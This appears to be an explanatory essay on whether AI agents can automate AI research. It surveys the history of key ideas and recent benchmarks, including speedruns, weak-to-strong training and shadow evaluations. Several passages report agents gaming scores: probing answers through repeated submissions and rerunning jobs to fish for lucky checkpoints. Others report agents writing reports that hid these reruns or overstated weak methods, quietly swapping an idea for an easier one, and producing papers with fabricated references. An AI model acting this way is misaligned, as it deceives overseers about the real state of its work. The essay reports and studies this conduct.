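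Beren Millidge argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that most of the missing gains came from better training data, and he notes that two data-labeling companies each had revenue of around $1 billion. If he is right, much of the progress came from filtering, labeling and generating text, which is closer to steady improvement than to a change in how researchers see a problem. Epoch AI thinks both data and scale matter, but isn't convinced that either fully explains the numbers. Gundlach and colleagues did not test the effect of data themselves, but they cite work in which most older web datasets were within a factor of three of one another in efficiency.

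The concentration might also reflect what researchers were looking for. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests that researchers may have found methods that work best at large scale because they were scaling up. Researchers with fixed budgets might have found more methods that help at any size.

Companies also keep some of their methods secret. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) compares 809 language models and attributes 14 to 34% of the differences in their performance to which company made them, after accounting for computation and progress shared across the field. Outsiders can't tell whether those companies have a few large ideas or hundreds of small ones.

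### Tracing the transformer, Chinchilla and backpropagation

Even if a few changes produced most of the gain, the premise also requires them to be ideas of a special kind. The transformer is the strongest candidate for such an idea. Its central component, attention, lets a model weigh every part of a text when processing any one part. In 2014, Dzmitry Bahdanau, Kyunghyun Cho and Yoshua Bengio added attention to a translation system that processed sentences one word at a time. In 2016, Ankur Parikh and colleagues used attention without this word-by-word processing to judge whether one sentence follows from another. In 2017, Ashish Vaswani and colleagues built the transformer, a translation system that combined attention with existing techniques for training deep networks, such as shortcuts that carry information past a layer.

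The transformer was new in removing sequential reading altogether and running several attention operations side by side. This bold simplification may have required restructuring, since most researchers assumed that a language model should read in order, but each main ingredient had already been published. The transformer's value became clear only with use, as the 2017 experiments were mainly about translation and could not have revealed the gains that later studies estimated. Ho and colleagues estimated that the transformer was equivalent to using 7.2 times as much computation, with a range from 3.3 to 45.7. Gundlach and colleagues allowed the gain to grow with scale and put it at 352 times.

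The second-largest gain in Gundlach and colleagues' analysis came from correcting a measurement. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI published formulas for dividing a training budget between a larger model and more data, and recommended putting most of any increase into the model. In 2022, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind concluded from training more than 400 models that model size and data should grow at the same rate, and demonstrated this with a model called Chinchilla. The question, the type of formula and the network design already existed. Hoffmann and colleagues contributed more careful experiments, which they had to run at many sizes to find the answer.

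Several researchers developed backpropagation, the method that nearly all neural networks learn by, during the 1970s and 1980s. It uses the chain rule of calculus, which is centuries old, to work backward from a network's error and calculate how much each weight contributed. Seppo Linnainmaa published the general calculation in 1970 without applying it to neural networks. In his 1974 thesis, Paul Werbos proposed using it to train adaptive models, and David Parker and Yann LeCun independently arrived at versions of it in the mid-1980s. In 1986, David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams showed that it could teach a network's inner layers useful features of the data. Researchers didn't know how far the method could go with enough data and computation until much larger experiments, such as AlexNet's in 2012.

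### Generative adversarial networks and the evening in the bar

The best-known discovery story in AI is about generative adversarial networks (GANs), which dominated image generation for several years. In a GAN, one neural network, the generator, produces images, and another, the discriminator, estimates whether each image is real or generated. The generator learns to increase the discriminator's error, while the discriminator learns to reduce it.

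In the popular version, told in MIT Technology Review's *The GANfather* (2018), Ian Goodfellow had the idea for generative adversarial networks while drinking with friends in Montreal in 2014. He went home and coded into the early hours, and his code worked the first time.

Goodfellow's own account in *Ian Goodfellow on Inventing GANs* (Bauman, 2025) supports most of this and adds much more detail. He says his friends wanted to check whether generated images were realistic by comparing statistics for every group of three pixels. A thousand pixels form more than 160 million such groups, so he told them that no program could fit the calculation into a graphics chip's memory. He suggested training a second network to learn which features to check, but they objected that training one network was hard enough.

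Ian Goodfellow had most of the pieces before he invented generative adversarial networks (GANs). In The Batch's *Ian Goodfellow*, he said he had already considered using something like a discriminator to score a speech synthesis contest, but had rejected the idea because entrants could cheat. In an *Ian Goodfellow interview* with Andrew Ng, he said he had worked on rival methods for most of his PhD and was looking for one that avoided all their disadvantages. According to Bhutani's *Interview with Deep Learning Researcher and The GANfather Dr. Ian Goodfellow*, he copied most of the code from a classifier he had built for an earlier paper, along with the classifier's settings. The coding took him about an hour, and he told Bauman that he was incredibly lucky it worked on the first run. He and his colleagues pulled an all-nighter later, when they were writing the paper.

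This story passes the checks on discovery stories better than Kekulé's. Goodfellow described it publicly within four years, and he says the first images are still in his sent email. He may well have had a sudden insight, but it came during an argument about a technical problem, after years of preparation. He also thinks a little alcohol helped him try an idea he might have dismissed in the laboratory, much as Loewi thought his dream had suspended his judgment.

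Jürgen Schmidhuber, another AI researcher, disputes how new the idea was. In a 2019 paper, *Generative Adversarial Networks are Special Cases of Artificial Curiosity (1990)*, he describes his 1990 system, in which one network chose actions and another predicted their effects. The first network was rewarded for the second's prediction errors, which drove it to explore. He argues that a GAN is the same system, except that the only action is producing an image and the only effect to predict is whether the image belongs to the training set. He also cites a 2010 version that lacked a source of randomness.

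Schmidhuber has a stake in whether the 2014 method counts as a special case of his own, and a special case is easier to see once someone has built it. His system was designed to explore an environment. Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, instead used the contest between two networks, a generator and a discriminator, to reproduce a set of data. They proved that in the ideal case the generator matches the data exactly and the discriminator can only guess. Still, if the principle had been in print for 24 years, the scarce contribution was connecting it to the right problem. A system that searched old papers for such connections might have found this one.

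### Sutton's bitter lesson

Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, made the most influential argument against the first premise in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). He argues that in 70 years of AI research, general methods that exploit growing computing power have beaten methods that build in human knowledge. Chess researchers tried to encode an understanding of the game, but the program that beat the world champion in 1997 relied on massive search. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat systems based on knowledge of words and the vocal tract. Go and computer vision followed a similar course. Sutton concludes that researchers should build in only methods that let machines make their own discoveries, such as search and learning.

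Researchers still had to find those general methods. Sutton's examples include learning by self-play in Go and convolution in vision, which applies the same filter across a whole image. He writes that computing power became available and "a means was found to put it to good use", which leaves open how hard it was to find. His history is strong evidence against the need for insight into chess or speech, but much weaker evidence against the need for insight into learning itself.

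The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that the computation used to train the largest models grows about fivefold a year. At that rate, the 352-fold gain estimated above for the transformer equals a little over three and a half years of growth. The actual delay without the transformer would have been longer, because LSTMs make poorer use of chips that do many calculations at once, and because the transformer's advantage grows with scale. Still, this rough comparison suggests that missing even the field's most valuable recent idea would have delayed progress by years rather than stopped it.

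### If AI can supply only small improvements

The improvements in Gundlach and colleagues' "everything else" category produced a 2.6-fold gain in 11 years. If AI systems could make only this kind of improvement, they would have to do so about 8.5 times as fast as people did to match the full 3,360-fold gain in the same time. If the true total was 22,000-fold and small improvements account for all of the difference, AI systems would need to be only about 3.5 times as fast. Either speed seems possible for systems that can run many experiments at once, provided that small improvements don't run out. Nobody knows whether they would. If the easy ones were used up, progress would again depend on finding something like the transformer.

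Gundlach and colleagues also left out reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem before answering. According to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, these were as big an improvement as the transformer on some benchmarks. Large advances have therefore continued since 2017, and a system limited to small improvements might have missed reasoning models too.

Researchers often can't tell a small improvement from a large one when they first propose it. Gundlach and colleagues warn that a change that looks modest in a small test, or even makes a small model worse, may matter greatly at large scale. Conversely, Epoch AI quotes Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, as saying that many changes look good at small scale and fail at large scale. An AI system that proposed thousands of modest changes might therefore include an important one. Finding it would depend on choosing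 which changes to test at large scale, because each of those tests is expensive.

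## AI agents on research tasks with a score

To find large improvements among many modest ones, an AI system must run experiments well and recognize which results are real. Scored tasks test these skills because a program grades every attempt. On several such tasks, agents have matched or beaten human results, mostly with ideas that people had already published.

### The optimizer speedrun

The AI company Prime Intellect ran one of the largest public experiments of this kind. Its *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* (August 2026) reports 153 runs by 18 models on a variant of the nanoGPT speedrun. In this variant, contestants try to reach a fixed prediction error in the fewest training steps, however long each step takes. They can change the optimizer, the starting weights and settings such as the learning rate, but not the data or the design of the network.

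Each agent had eight high-end chips and no internet access. It started from a training script that needed 3,290 steps, and its instructions said that a better method existed. The best human entry, which was still awaiting approval, needed 2,600. Anthropic's Fable 5 got down to 2,726, so it closed this share of the gap:

(3,290 − 2,726) / (3,290 − 2,600) = 564 / 690 = 81.7%

The percentage measures steps saved, not research effort. If the easiest savings come first, saving the remaining 126 steps could take more work than saving the first 564.

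| Model | Steps after 24 hours | Best result | Share of gap closed | Length of run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 3,010 | 2,726 | 81.7% | 8.7 days |
| Opus 5 | 3,045 | 2,920 | 53.6% | 2.9 days |
| Kimi K3 | 3,125 | 2,930 | 52.2% | 3.6 days |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3,160 | 3,042 | 35.9% | 6.1 days |
| GPT-5.5 | 3,234 | 3,234 | 8.1% | 1.1 days |

Luck is unlikely to explain the individual records. To set a record, an agent had to train the model eight times from fixed random seeds, the numbers that determine the random choices in a training run. The average result had to beat the target by a margin that chance alone would produce about once in a thousand tries.

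The ranking of the models is less certain. Two runs of the same model were typically about 54 steps apart after a day, so Fable 5's early lead of 35 steps over Opus 5 could be due to chance. Prime Intellect usually started at least three runs per model and continued only the most promising one. Fable 5's run also lasted three times as long as Opus 5's. Run length doesn't explain all the differences, however, since GPT-5.6 Sol ran for six days and closed only about a third of the gap.

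A similar test, NanoGPT-Bench from the company Intology, produced a much lower figure. According to Prime Intellect, agents in that test recovered less than 10% of five months of human progress. They had about 2.7 days on one machine, also without internet access. The two percentages measure different gaps, so they aren't directly comparable. Results also depend heavily on the model. GPT-5.5 closed only 8.1% of the gap in Prime Intellect's own test.

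### Running and reading experiments

No run produced a fundamentally new method. Prime Intellect found that almost every model generated the same winning ideas, all of which resembled published ones. The models differed mainly in how they ran experiments and what they concluded from the results.

Weaker models often rejected a whole family of methods after one failed run, or took a crash in their own code as evidence against an idea. Grok 4.5 twice discarded a useful technique because of its own bugs. Stronger models repeated borderline tests with three seeds and kept small gains that might add up. They also retested changes that had failed, because a change that did nothing in one version of the script could help in another. One late retest saved 31 steps. When Fable 5 ran out of single changes that worked, it tried pairs of changes that each made things worse alone but helped together.

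The agents also had to work out how much of a result was noise. Prime Intellect's instructions slightly overstated the random variation between training runs. In 62 of about 100 agent runs, the agent measured the variation itself, and these runs were mostly near the top of the results. In 42, the agent also discovered that training twice from the same seed gives slightly different results, which the instructions had deliberately left out. This variation is much smaller than the variation between seeds, so an agent that knew about it could compare two methods on the same seed and detect smaller improvements without using more compute.

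Some agents built small simulations before using the expensive chips. Kimi K3, for example, simulated the approximate calculation that the Muon optimizer uses to even out its changes to the model, and found coefficients that made it almost exact. The idea was sensible, but Kimi K3 had to test it in real training to find out that it didn't help. The prediction error got slightly worse, from 3.287 to 3.289, and the agent revised its hypothesis.

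### When agents had to be original

Prime Intellect was surprised by how little novelty it saw, and could not tell whether the contest or the models were responsible. An earlier experiment, reported in Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (May 2026), addressed this more directly. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 worked on the same contest with internet access and did about 10,000 training runs. Opus reached 2,930 steps, when the best human result was 2,990. Both agents relied heavily on methods that human contestants had posted. Opus found one of the most important, Contra-Muon, only because Prime Intellect restarted it and it looked at the latest entries again. The restart helped by giving Opus new information, as a chance cue might help a person during a break.

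In one phase, the agents could test only ideas that passed a novelty check, and neither agent improved on the baseline. This supports the objection, since the same agents set records when they could borrow ideas. But it was one attempt by two models, on a problem that many people had already worked on. Most new human ideas fail too, and no human contestants worked under the same rule for comparison.

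Other evidence from the speedrun suggests that agents' own contributions were modest in early 2026. Four official records in the timed version of the contest credit an AI agent alongside a person, and METR (2026) described the agents' contributions as relatively shallow.

In July, METR (2026) compared agents with people by cost. It defined an agent's "expenditure horizon" as the budget at which the agent and human researchers would achieve the same improvement. The agent is the better buy only below that budget. From interviews with two frequent contestants, METR estimated that a 1% speedup takes about 16 hours of human work, which costs roughly $2,500. Six agents had horizons between $0 and $3,000. At METR's estimated rate, $3,000 of human work would produce a speedup of only about 1.2%.

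METR calls its estimate of human costs highly uncertain, and most of the agents' spending went to experiments that a better setup could have run more cheaply. However, METR thinks lower costs are unlikely to raise the largest speedup the agents could reach.

### Training a strong model with a weak teacher

Anthropic has tested agents on an open problem in AI safety. People may one day have to supervise AI systems more capable than they are. To study this, researchers train a strong model on a weaker model's answers, which are often wrong, and try to make the strong model outperform the weaker one. In April 2026, *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, tested nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 on this problem. The agents worked in parallel and shared their findings.

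Their score was the performance gap recovered (PGR):

PGR = (student's score − teacher's score) / (score after training on correct answers − teacher's score)

Suppose the weak teacher is right 60% of the time, and the strong model would be right 80% of the time if it trained on correct answers. If the strong model learns from the weak teacher instead and is right 75% of the time, its PGR is 0.75. A PGR of 0 means the strong model is no better than its teacher, and a PGR of 1 means it does as well as if it had trained on correct answers.

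The main task was to judge which of two chatbot replies was better. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days for about $18,000.

The comparison favored the agents. They worked for a total of 800 hours, whereas two people have at most 336 hours between them in a week. The researchers were also tuning existing methods, while the agents could invent their own. And the agents could submit as many answers as they liked and see the score each time, so they could adapt to the test data. Some changed one uncertain answer at a time and checked whether the score rose, which revealed the correct answer. The 0.97 may therefore be too high, though the best method also beat the human-tuned ones on separate mathematics and coding data.

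Wen and colleagues then tried another of the leading methods, which had a PGR of 0.78, on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system. It improved the score by 0.5 points, which was within the noise. They suspect that their way of asking the model for its judgments was too crude, and they tested only one method. Still, the result is a reason to doubt that gains on small models will carry over to large ones.

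Some of the methods were unusual. One reached 0.75 by keeping a training example only if the weak teacher's label fitted a pattern in the strong model's internal representations, for instance if similar examples had the same label. Wen and colleagues thought people would not have considered some of these ideas, though this was their impression and not a measurement of novelty. Several ideas succeeded in directions the researchers had expected to fail. Other methods combined published techniques.

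The agents also did better when each started from a different, loosely described direction. Without these directions, they soon converged on a few approaches. Wen and colleagues suggest that such research may need diversity more than taste. If so, part of what looks like a lack of insight could be easy to fix, because writing a list of varied directions takes much less skill than knowing which one will work.

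### Ten alignment failures and 28 researchers

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, a later Anthropic study by Chen, Wen and Kirchner, examined whether human ideas would improve the agents' work. It covered ten kinds of misbehavior, including deception, flattery and giving in to attempts to bypass a model's safety training. For each one, five Claude Opus 4.8 agents had up to 48 hours to find ways of training a small model to behave better. Each attempt could use one chip for about half an hour.

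Three to five benchmarks measured each failure. The score on each benchmark was the share of the gap to perfect behavior that the new training closed. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these scores, so a method had to improve every benchmark to score above zero overall. Anthropic reports that the agents closed between 26% and 96% of the gap. For all ten failures, the top method also improved behavior on a benchmark the agents had never seen.

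For comparison, 28 researchers with AI safety experience spent up to eight hours each devising methods, and submitted 30 ideas for seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea in all seven cases, after an average of 6.4 hours. But the agents tried roughly 150 methods per failure and kept the best, while the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing a result, so Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison. The result mainly shows that making many attempts and testing them works better than making a few without testing.

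Chen and colleagues made a fairer comparison by giving each human idea to a new group of agents as a starting point. These 30 runs did about as well as 30 others in which the agents chose their own direction, so the experts' new ideas made no measurable difference. But the agents in both groups had read a survey of existing human research. When Chen and colleagues removed the survey from a run on flattery, the score fell from 29.4% to 20.7%. The agents may therefore have depended on earlier human ideas, but this is weak evidence because each condition had only one run.

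Without a novelty requirement, the agents mostly copied the dominant approach in the literature. On flattery, for example, 98% of their methods trained the model on its own non-flattering answers. Chen and colleagues then ran two more agents that could test a method only if another model judged it sufficiently new. Their winning methods received higher novelty ratings than the human ideas and matched or beat the ordinary runs on the benchmarks. In a broader audit of the models' behavior, the novel method did much better on power seeking and worse on flattery.

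This result is better than the speedrun agents' result under a similar rule. Chen and colleagues used a newer model, and people may have searched less thoroughly for ways to fix these failures in small models than for ways to win the speedrun. A language model judged the methods' novelty, so some of them may be less new than they were rated.

The study also included a test on a much more capable model. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours creating training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, taken before most of its alignment training. The resulting model scored 65% on an alignment audit, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. This result is more encouraging than the earlier attempt with Sonnet 4, although the agent was optimizing its score on the same audit.

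### Measuring the distance from human designs

These studies mostly judge novelty by impression. In *When AI Designs AI*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) tried to measure it. They collected 327 descriptions of human methods for six machine learning tasks, such as identifying bird species and forecasting the weather. They divided the methods for each task into modules, parts that do a particular job, and listed the choices people had made for each module.

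The distance between two methods is the number of modules in which they differ. Suppose an image classifier has four modules: the network, the way it crops images, the error measure it trains on, and the way it combines predictions. An agent's method that differs from a human one only in the error measure is at a distance of 1 from it. Yang and colleagues measured the distance from each agent-designed method to the nearest human method, ignoring differences in settings and minor differences in code.

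Six agents attempted six tasks, both with and without a folder of human papers and code. Each of the 72 configurations allowed up to 24 hours on one older chip and up to ten submissions. In 10 of the 72, the agent matched or beat the best human result. Eight of these successes were on one task, classifying the emotions in short texts.

Of the methods the agents designed, 45.3% had the same modules as an existing human method, and another 28.4% differed in only one. Only 3.2% did not fit the design spaces, and none of those ranked in the top quarter for its task. All ten successful configurations did best by combining the predictions of several models, a standard way to gain accuracy.

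Yang and colleagues built the spaces from the human methods themselves, so people would score 100% on the same measure. The 96.8% figure is therefore not good evidence that agents only imitate. A fair comparison would build each space from older human methods only, then measure how far newer human methods and agent-designed ones lie from it. Much human research might also turn out to be recombination, as the history of the transformer suggests.

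"Inside" is also a broad category. If an agent made a choice that no human method had used but that fitted an existing module, Yang and colleagues added the choice to the space and counted the method as inside. Muon would have counted as inside when it was invented if the space had a module for the optimizer. Only 4.7% of the agents' choices within the spaces were new in this way. That is stronger evidence of imitation than the 96.8% figure, but it also has no human figure for comparison.

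The agents may also have been imitating partly out of habit. Most had internet access, but they searched for existing methods in only 2 of the 60 configurations where they could have. When they had the folder of papers and code, they opened 5.4% of it. They seem to have relied on what they had learned in training, and they kept returning to a few familiar designs in their submissions.

### Whether agents can recognize a good idea

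An agent might fail to improve because it has no good ideas or because it can't tell which of its ideas are good. Zeng, Lan and colleagues argued in *The Resolution Hypothesis* (November 2026) that the second problem is often the bottleneck. They studied systems that improve an agent without retraining its model, by rewriting its prompts, its stored skills and memories, or the software around it. Such a system proposes a change, tests the agent with it, and keeps the change if the score goes up.

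One study first checked whether good proposals exist. It had a model write 100 skills, which are short sets of instructions, and tested each one 16 times on ten tasks that an agent completes by typing commands. The agent succeeded 49.2% of the time with an average skill and an estimated 61.8% of the time with the best skill for each task. Most of this increase came from noise, because the highest of 100 noisy scores would be above average even if all the skills were equally good. After correcting for this, the best skills were only about 3.3 points better than average.

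Zeng and colleagues then checked whether the usual tests could identify the better of two skills. In a second set of 100 skills, they compared pairs by running the agent once with each skill and choosing the one that scored higher. This picked the better skill 49.7% of the time, no better than chance. Asking a language model to read the full record of each attempt didn't help.

These errors add up when a system repeats the process. In 16 long runs, the systems' own scores rose by 7 to 9 points because the systems selected agents that had scored well by chance. When Zeng and colleagues tested the resulting agents more carefully, the true change ranged from a gain of 0.4 points to a loss of 3.2.

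More testing can reduce this problem, but the cost rises quickly. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of Δ points between two methods at the usual level of significance, a researcher needs about this many runs of each:

N ≈ 15.7 × (s / Δ)²

On the command-line tasks, the standard deviation of the score from a single run, s, was about 4.1 points. The advantage claimed for a new method is typically 3.4 points, so a reliable comparison takes about 23 runs of each method. Detecting an advantage half as large takes four times as many runs. Of 171 published results that Zeng and colleagues examined, only 6 were averages of more than one run.

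Some published gains were far too large to be noise, so Zeng and colleagues looked for their causes. Adding one sentence to the original prompt usually reproduced about 90% of the gain. The sentence typically exploited a weakness in the grading, for example by telling the agent to use the only answer format the grader accepted. When the researchers fixed the grading, the median gain fell from 17.6 points to 0.8.

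The hypothesis is about agents' instructions, not AI research in general. Zeng and colleagues note that systems that evolve programs have made steady progress, and a computer can score those programs without noise. But the speedrun results fit the hypothesis well. The best models there were the ones that handled noise carefully, and the apparent progress of two older models, GPT-5 and Opus 4.1, disappeared when METR repeated their tests.

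Careless testing might help explain why agents seem unoriginal. In its May experiment, Prime Intellect noticed that agents often tested a new optimizer without first adjusting its learning rate, then gave up on it. They dropped one method, SOAP, early on, but it later became part of the combination that set the record. An agent that tests this carelessly will reject most unfamiliar ideas, because it compares them with established methods whose settings people have already tuned. Better testing would then make agents look more inventive without changing how they generate ideas, but it would not help if agents never propose the ideas a field needs.

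### What a score leaves out

People had done much of the research before any of these agents started. They chose the problem, decided what to measure and built a test that was hard to cheat. Wen and colleagues expect that designing such tests will become the main bottleneck as agents take over proposing and trying ideas.

A contest's rules can also exclude the most important kind of idea. The optimizer speedrun fixes the network design, so no entry could introduce a new architecture like the transformer. METR looks for problems where progress is regular and takes few resources to check, because it can't otherwise estimate what a given budget should achieve. It warns that simplifying AI research in this way could make agents look more useful than they are. Fields that advance through occasional breakthroughs make poor benchmarks, so benchmarks contain few of the cases the objection depends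 on.

A method can also score well while harming the model in other ways. Chen and colleagues rejected any method that clearly damaged a model's general abilities, but their check could detect only drops of more than about 11 to 13 points in following instructions. In all ten failures, the winning method made the model worse at this, by about 10 to 12 points in half of the cases. Any one of these drops could be due to chance, but it is unlikely that all ten were.

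Finally, agents can exploit a score. In the study by Chen and colleagues, a monitor caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, and most of these agents had rerun the same method in the hope of a luckier score. Wen and colleagues tried to make their tasks resistant to cheating but predicted none of the tricks their agents found. Someone had to notice that a rising score no longer meant progress. In shadow evaluations and other open-ended tests, agents have to make that judgment themselves.

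## AI agents on open-ended research and unseen ideas

In a shadow evaluation, an agent works on the central question of a research paper that is not yet public. The paper's authors then grade the result as if it were a conference submission. The agent can't look up the findings, and the graders have spent months on the same question. Kirgis and colleagues introduced this method in August 2026 and applied it to two papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference.

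### Two unpublished papers

One paper was about personas, the stable patterns of behavior that language models show. The agent had to find out whether researchers can split a persona into traits and control each one by changing the model's weights. The other paper was about models that make predictions from tables of data, such as medical or financial records. Their accuracy can fall without warning when new data differ from the data they were trained on. The agent had to design an alarm that detects this fall without access to the correct answers and ignores harmless changes in the data.

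Claude Opus 4.8 had six days for each project, $3,000 to spend on model use, further credit for renting chips, and full access to the web. It could also delegate parts of a task to subagents, which are separate copies of a model. Kirgis and colleagues stepped in to fix a software bug, extend the original five-day deadline by a day, and ask for a more readable rewrite.

The agents did the engineering well. They reviewed the literature, repaired rented machines that kept crashing, and ran hundreds of experiments. This surprised the project's collaborators, most of whom had predicted in a survey that the agents would get stuck on errors they couldn't fix. The same survey gave a median chance of 30% that a paper would earn at least a weak acceptance. In the event, the original authors clearly rejected both:

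| Criterion | Persona paper | Alarm paper |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | 2/4 | 1/4 |
| Clarity | 1/4 | 2/4 |
| Significance | 2/4 | 2/4 |
| Originality | 3/4 | 2/4 |
| Overall | 2/6 | 1/6 |

Originality was the highest of the four component scores for the persona paper and tied for highest for the alarm paper. If the agents' main weakness were a shortage of ideas, one would expect originality to score lower. But a one-point difference from one reviewer means little, and the written reviews were harsher, with complaints that neither paper made a novel contribution.

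### Good starting ideas and poor follow-through

The finding most relevant to the objection is that the original authors found the agents' starting hypotheses reasonable, interesting, and similar to their own early approaches. The agents then tested these hypotheses badly.

The persona agent planned to spend 36 to 48 hours comparing three methods. The first method gave some basic positive results, so the agent ignored the other two and stopped exploring after five hours. The alarm agent considered six approaches and rejected them all within 14 hours, mostly based on artificial changes to the data. It then wrote a paper arguing that no signal inside the model could do the job. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed that paper, called the conclusion "a huge leap" from a few unsuccessful attempts. Both agents started with their most ambitious hypothesis and rejected hypotheses too easily, which left them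 with the least interesting ones.

Criticism didn't help the agents much. They sent their drafts to a subagent acting as a referee and to outside AI reviewing tools. Over about fifteen rounds of revision, the subagent never recommended acceptance. It raised many of the same problems as the human reviewers, including hand-picked examples, but mixed them with minor complaints. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. David Africa, who co-wrote the original persona paper, noticed that each time the agent gave up a hypothesis, it replaced it with a narrower, duller one.

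This suggests that current models recognize poor research more easily than they improve it. But both papers deserved rejection, so the experiment can't show whether the AI referee would have recognized a good one.

Neither agent ever abandoned its overall approach and started again. If breaks help people mainly by letting them forget a wrong approach, a fresh start might have helped the agents too. They could have given the problem to a subagent that knew nothing of the failed attempts, but they rarely used subagents this way, though they used them often. Both agents also finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

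More reasoning before each step helped only partly. In trial runs with reasoning switched off, the literature reviews and writing were much worse, but the basic failures were the same.

### A second model and the limits of the study

Kirgis and colleagues repeated the alarm project with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, running in Codex, the company's software for agents. It did better by using a real dataset that had changed over time, but otherwise failed in similar ways. It ran experiments that were too small and made no novel contribution. It also spent its $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on trying different hypotheses, and started testing a candidate at a larger scale only after most of the money was gone.

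The second run makes it less likely that a quirk of one model or one piece of software caused the failures, but the study covers only two papers. The graders knew that an AI had written the work, and they may have preferred their own way of answering the question. The agents had to produce a paper whatever they found, which may have encouraged the alarm agent to present its failure as a discovery. Several members of the core team were already known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without limit, and they acknowledge that this could have affected the study's design and interpretation.

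There is also no human comparison, because the original authors took months and nobody gave another team of researchers six days and the same resources. Such a team might also have failed, though perhaps in a different way. It would be useful to know whether they would have gone back to the two methods that the persona agent ignored.

### Rediscovering a training method

An unseen-idea test checks whether an AI can match a human discovery that was absent from its training data. The human result provides the standard, whereas a shadow evaluation relies on a reviewer's opinion. Owen and Bye (2026) report the first results of such a test, Epoch AI's InnovationEval, in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*

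The human discovery was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a way for a model to learn from its own mistakes. For example, when a model practicing programming writes a program that crashes, ordinary reinforcement learning uses only the fact that the attempt failed, while SDPO also uses the error message. The model rereads its attempt with the error message, which changes its predictions about what to write next. Training then moves the model toward those better-informed predictions, so that it learns to make them without the message. The same model is both teacher and student, and the only difference is that the teacher has seen the feedback.

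GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Fable 5 each had 3,000 hours of chip time, no internet access, and a strong existing method to beat. Any new training method with gains similar to SDPO's would have counted, so they did not have to reinvent SDPO.

Neither model's method came close to matching SDPO. On a generous reading, GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain over the existing method, but it made training much slower. The figure fell to 15% when Owen and Bye compared the methods after similar amounts of training time and excluded improvements outside the scope of the task. Even this small gain seems to have come from methods Sol had already learned. Fable 5's method produced no improvement.

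Both models also wrote misleading reports. They repeated nearly identical training runs, which made it more likely that one would score well by chance. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model being trained), but its final report mentioned them only in passing. Sol's report did not mention its reruns. Both reports also described the new methods in detail without making clear that these methods had little effect or that they were based on earlier work.

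The agents in the shadow evaluations behaved better. Kirgis and colleagues found no significant cheating, and the agents gave up attractive claims when the evidence went against them. One possible reason is that InnovationEval gave the agents a number to increase, and the shadow evaluations did not.

### When the agents knew the method

By the time Epoch AI finished the study, newer models had been released whose training data probably included the SDPO paper. That made them unsuitable for a fair test on an unseen idea, but their results could still show whether knowing the idea was enough.

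OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got the highest score of any model by partly rebuilding SDPO from memory, though it never mentioned SDPO in its report. Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO but gave up after several experiments went badly. Owen and Bye also gave Fable 5 the text of the original paper. None of the three matched the original result, so implementing ideas was a bottleneck, as well as coming up with them.

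If a model can't reach 100% even when given the method, a low score without it, such as the 15% figure, can't be attributed to a lack of ideas alone. It would be fairer to compare each model's score with its own score when given the paper.

The standard is also demanding because Epoch AI chose SDPO after it had succeeded. Many researchers trying to improve training methods with 3,000 hours of chip time would presumably fail to find anything as good, and their failures would mostly go unpublished. InnovationEval has so far tested only this one method, which may be unusually hard or easy to find. Epoch AI plans to expand and repeat the test, which could give early warning of a change.

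According to Kirgis and colleagues, Anthropic deliberately limited Fable 5's abilities in frontier AI research. If those limits affected Epoch AI's test, Fable 5's failure there understates what the underlying model could do. The limits evidently did not prevent all such work, since Fable 5 had the best result in the optimizer speedrun.

Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan (2026), in *ResearchGym*, ran a similar test on several papers. They gave an agent based on GPT-5 the setting of five published papers but withheld each paper's main method. The agent made three attempts at each task and beat the existing methods in only 1 of the 15 attempts. That attempt also beat the human authors' solution, from a paper that a leading conference had highlighted. The agent could therefore sometimes match a good human result, but not reliably, though GPT-5 is now several generations old.

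### Other tests of whole projects

*Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (Trehan and Chopra, January 2026) describes four attempts to have AI agents produce a machine learning paper from start to finish. The agents generated ideas by combining pairs of existing papers, and the researchers asked those papers' authors for advice before choosing which ideas to pursue. Three of the four attempts failed during the experiments or the evaluation. The fourth led to a paper at a conference that required AI systems as first authors.

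Agents commonly failed by swapping the idea for something easier. In one project, the agent was supposed to combine a planning method with a model that predicts how an environment will change. Training was slow, and the agent hit a limit after completing 1% of the steps. It treated the delay as an error and rewrote the program to use a simpler, more familiar method. The new program could run, but it no longer tested the idea. The agents also kept installing outdated software that was common in their training data, even when their instructions said otherwise, which resembles fixation in people.

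A larger study found similar problems. In *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) let three commercial agents choose topics within 13 areas of computer science and do all the remaining work. Their system, ResearchArena, produced 117 papers. An AI reviewer that read only the finished papers gave Claude Code's an average score of 5.45 out of 10, slightly above its estimated average of 5.42 for human submissions to a major conference. But this reviewer was poor at telling strong papers from weak ones. It scored accepted human papers only 0.25 points higher than rejected ones, while human reviewers had scored the same accepted papers 1.52 points higher.

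When AI reviewers could also see the code and experiment logs, the scores of all three agents dropped. Zhang and colleagues then inspected the papers and concluded that none met the standard of a top conference.

| Problem | Codex | Claude Code | Kimi Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paper doesn't match the actual experiments or results | 5% | 31% | 77% |
| Contains fabricated references | 8% | 36% | 72% |
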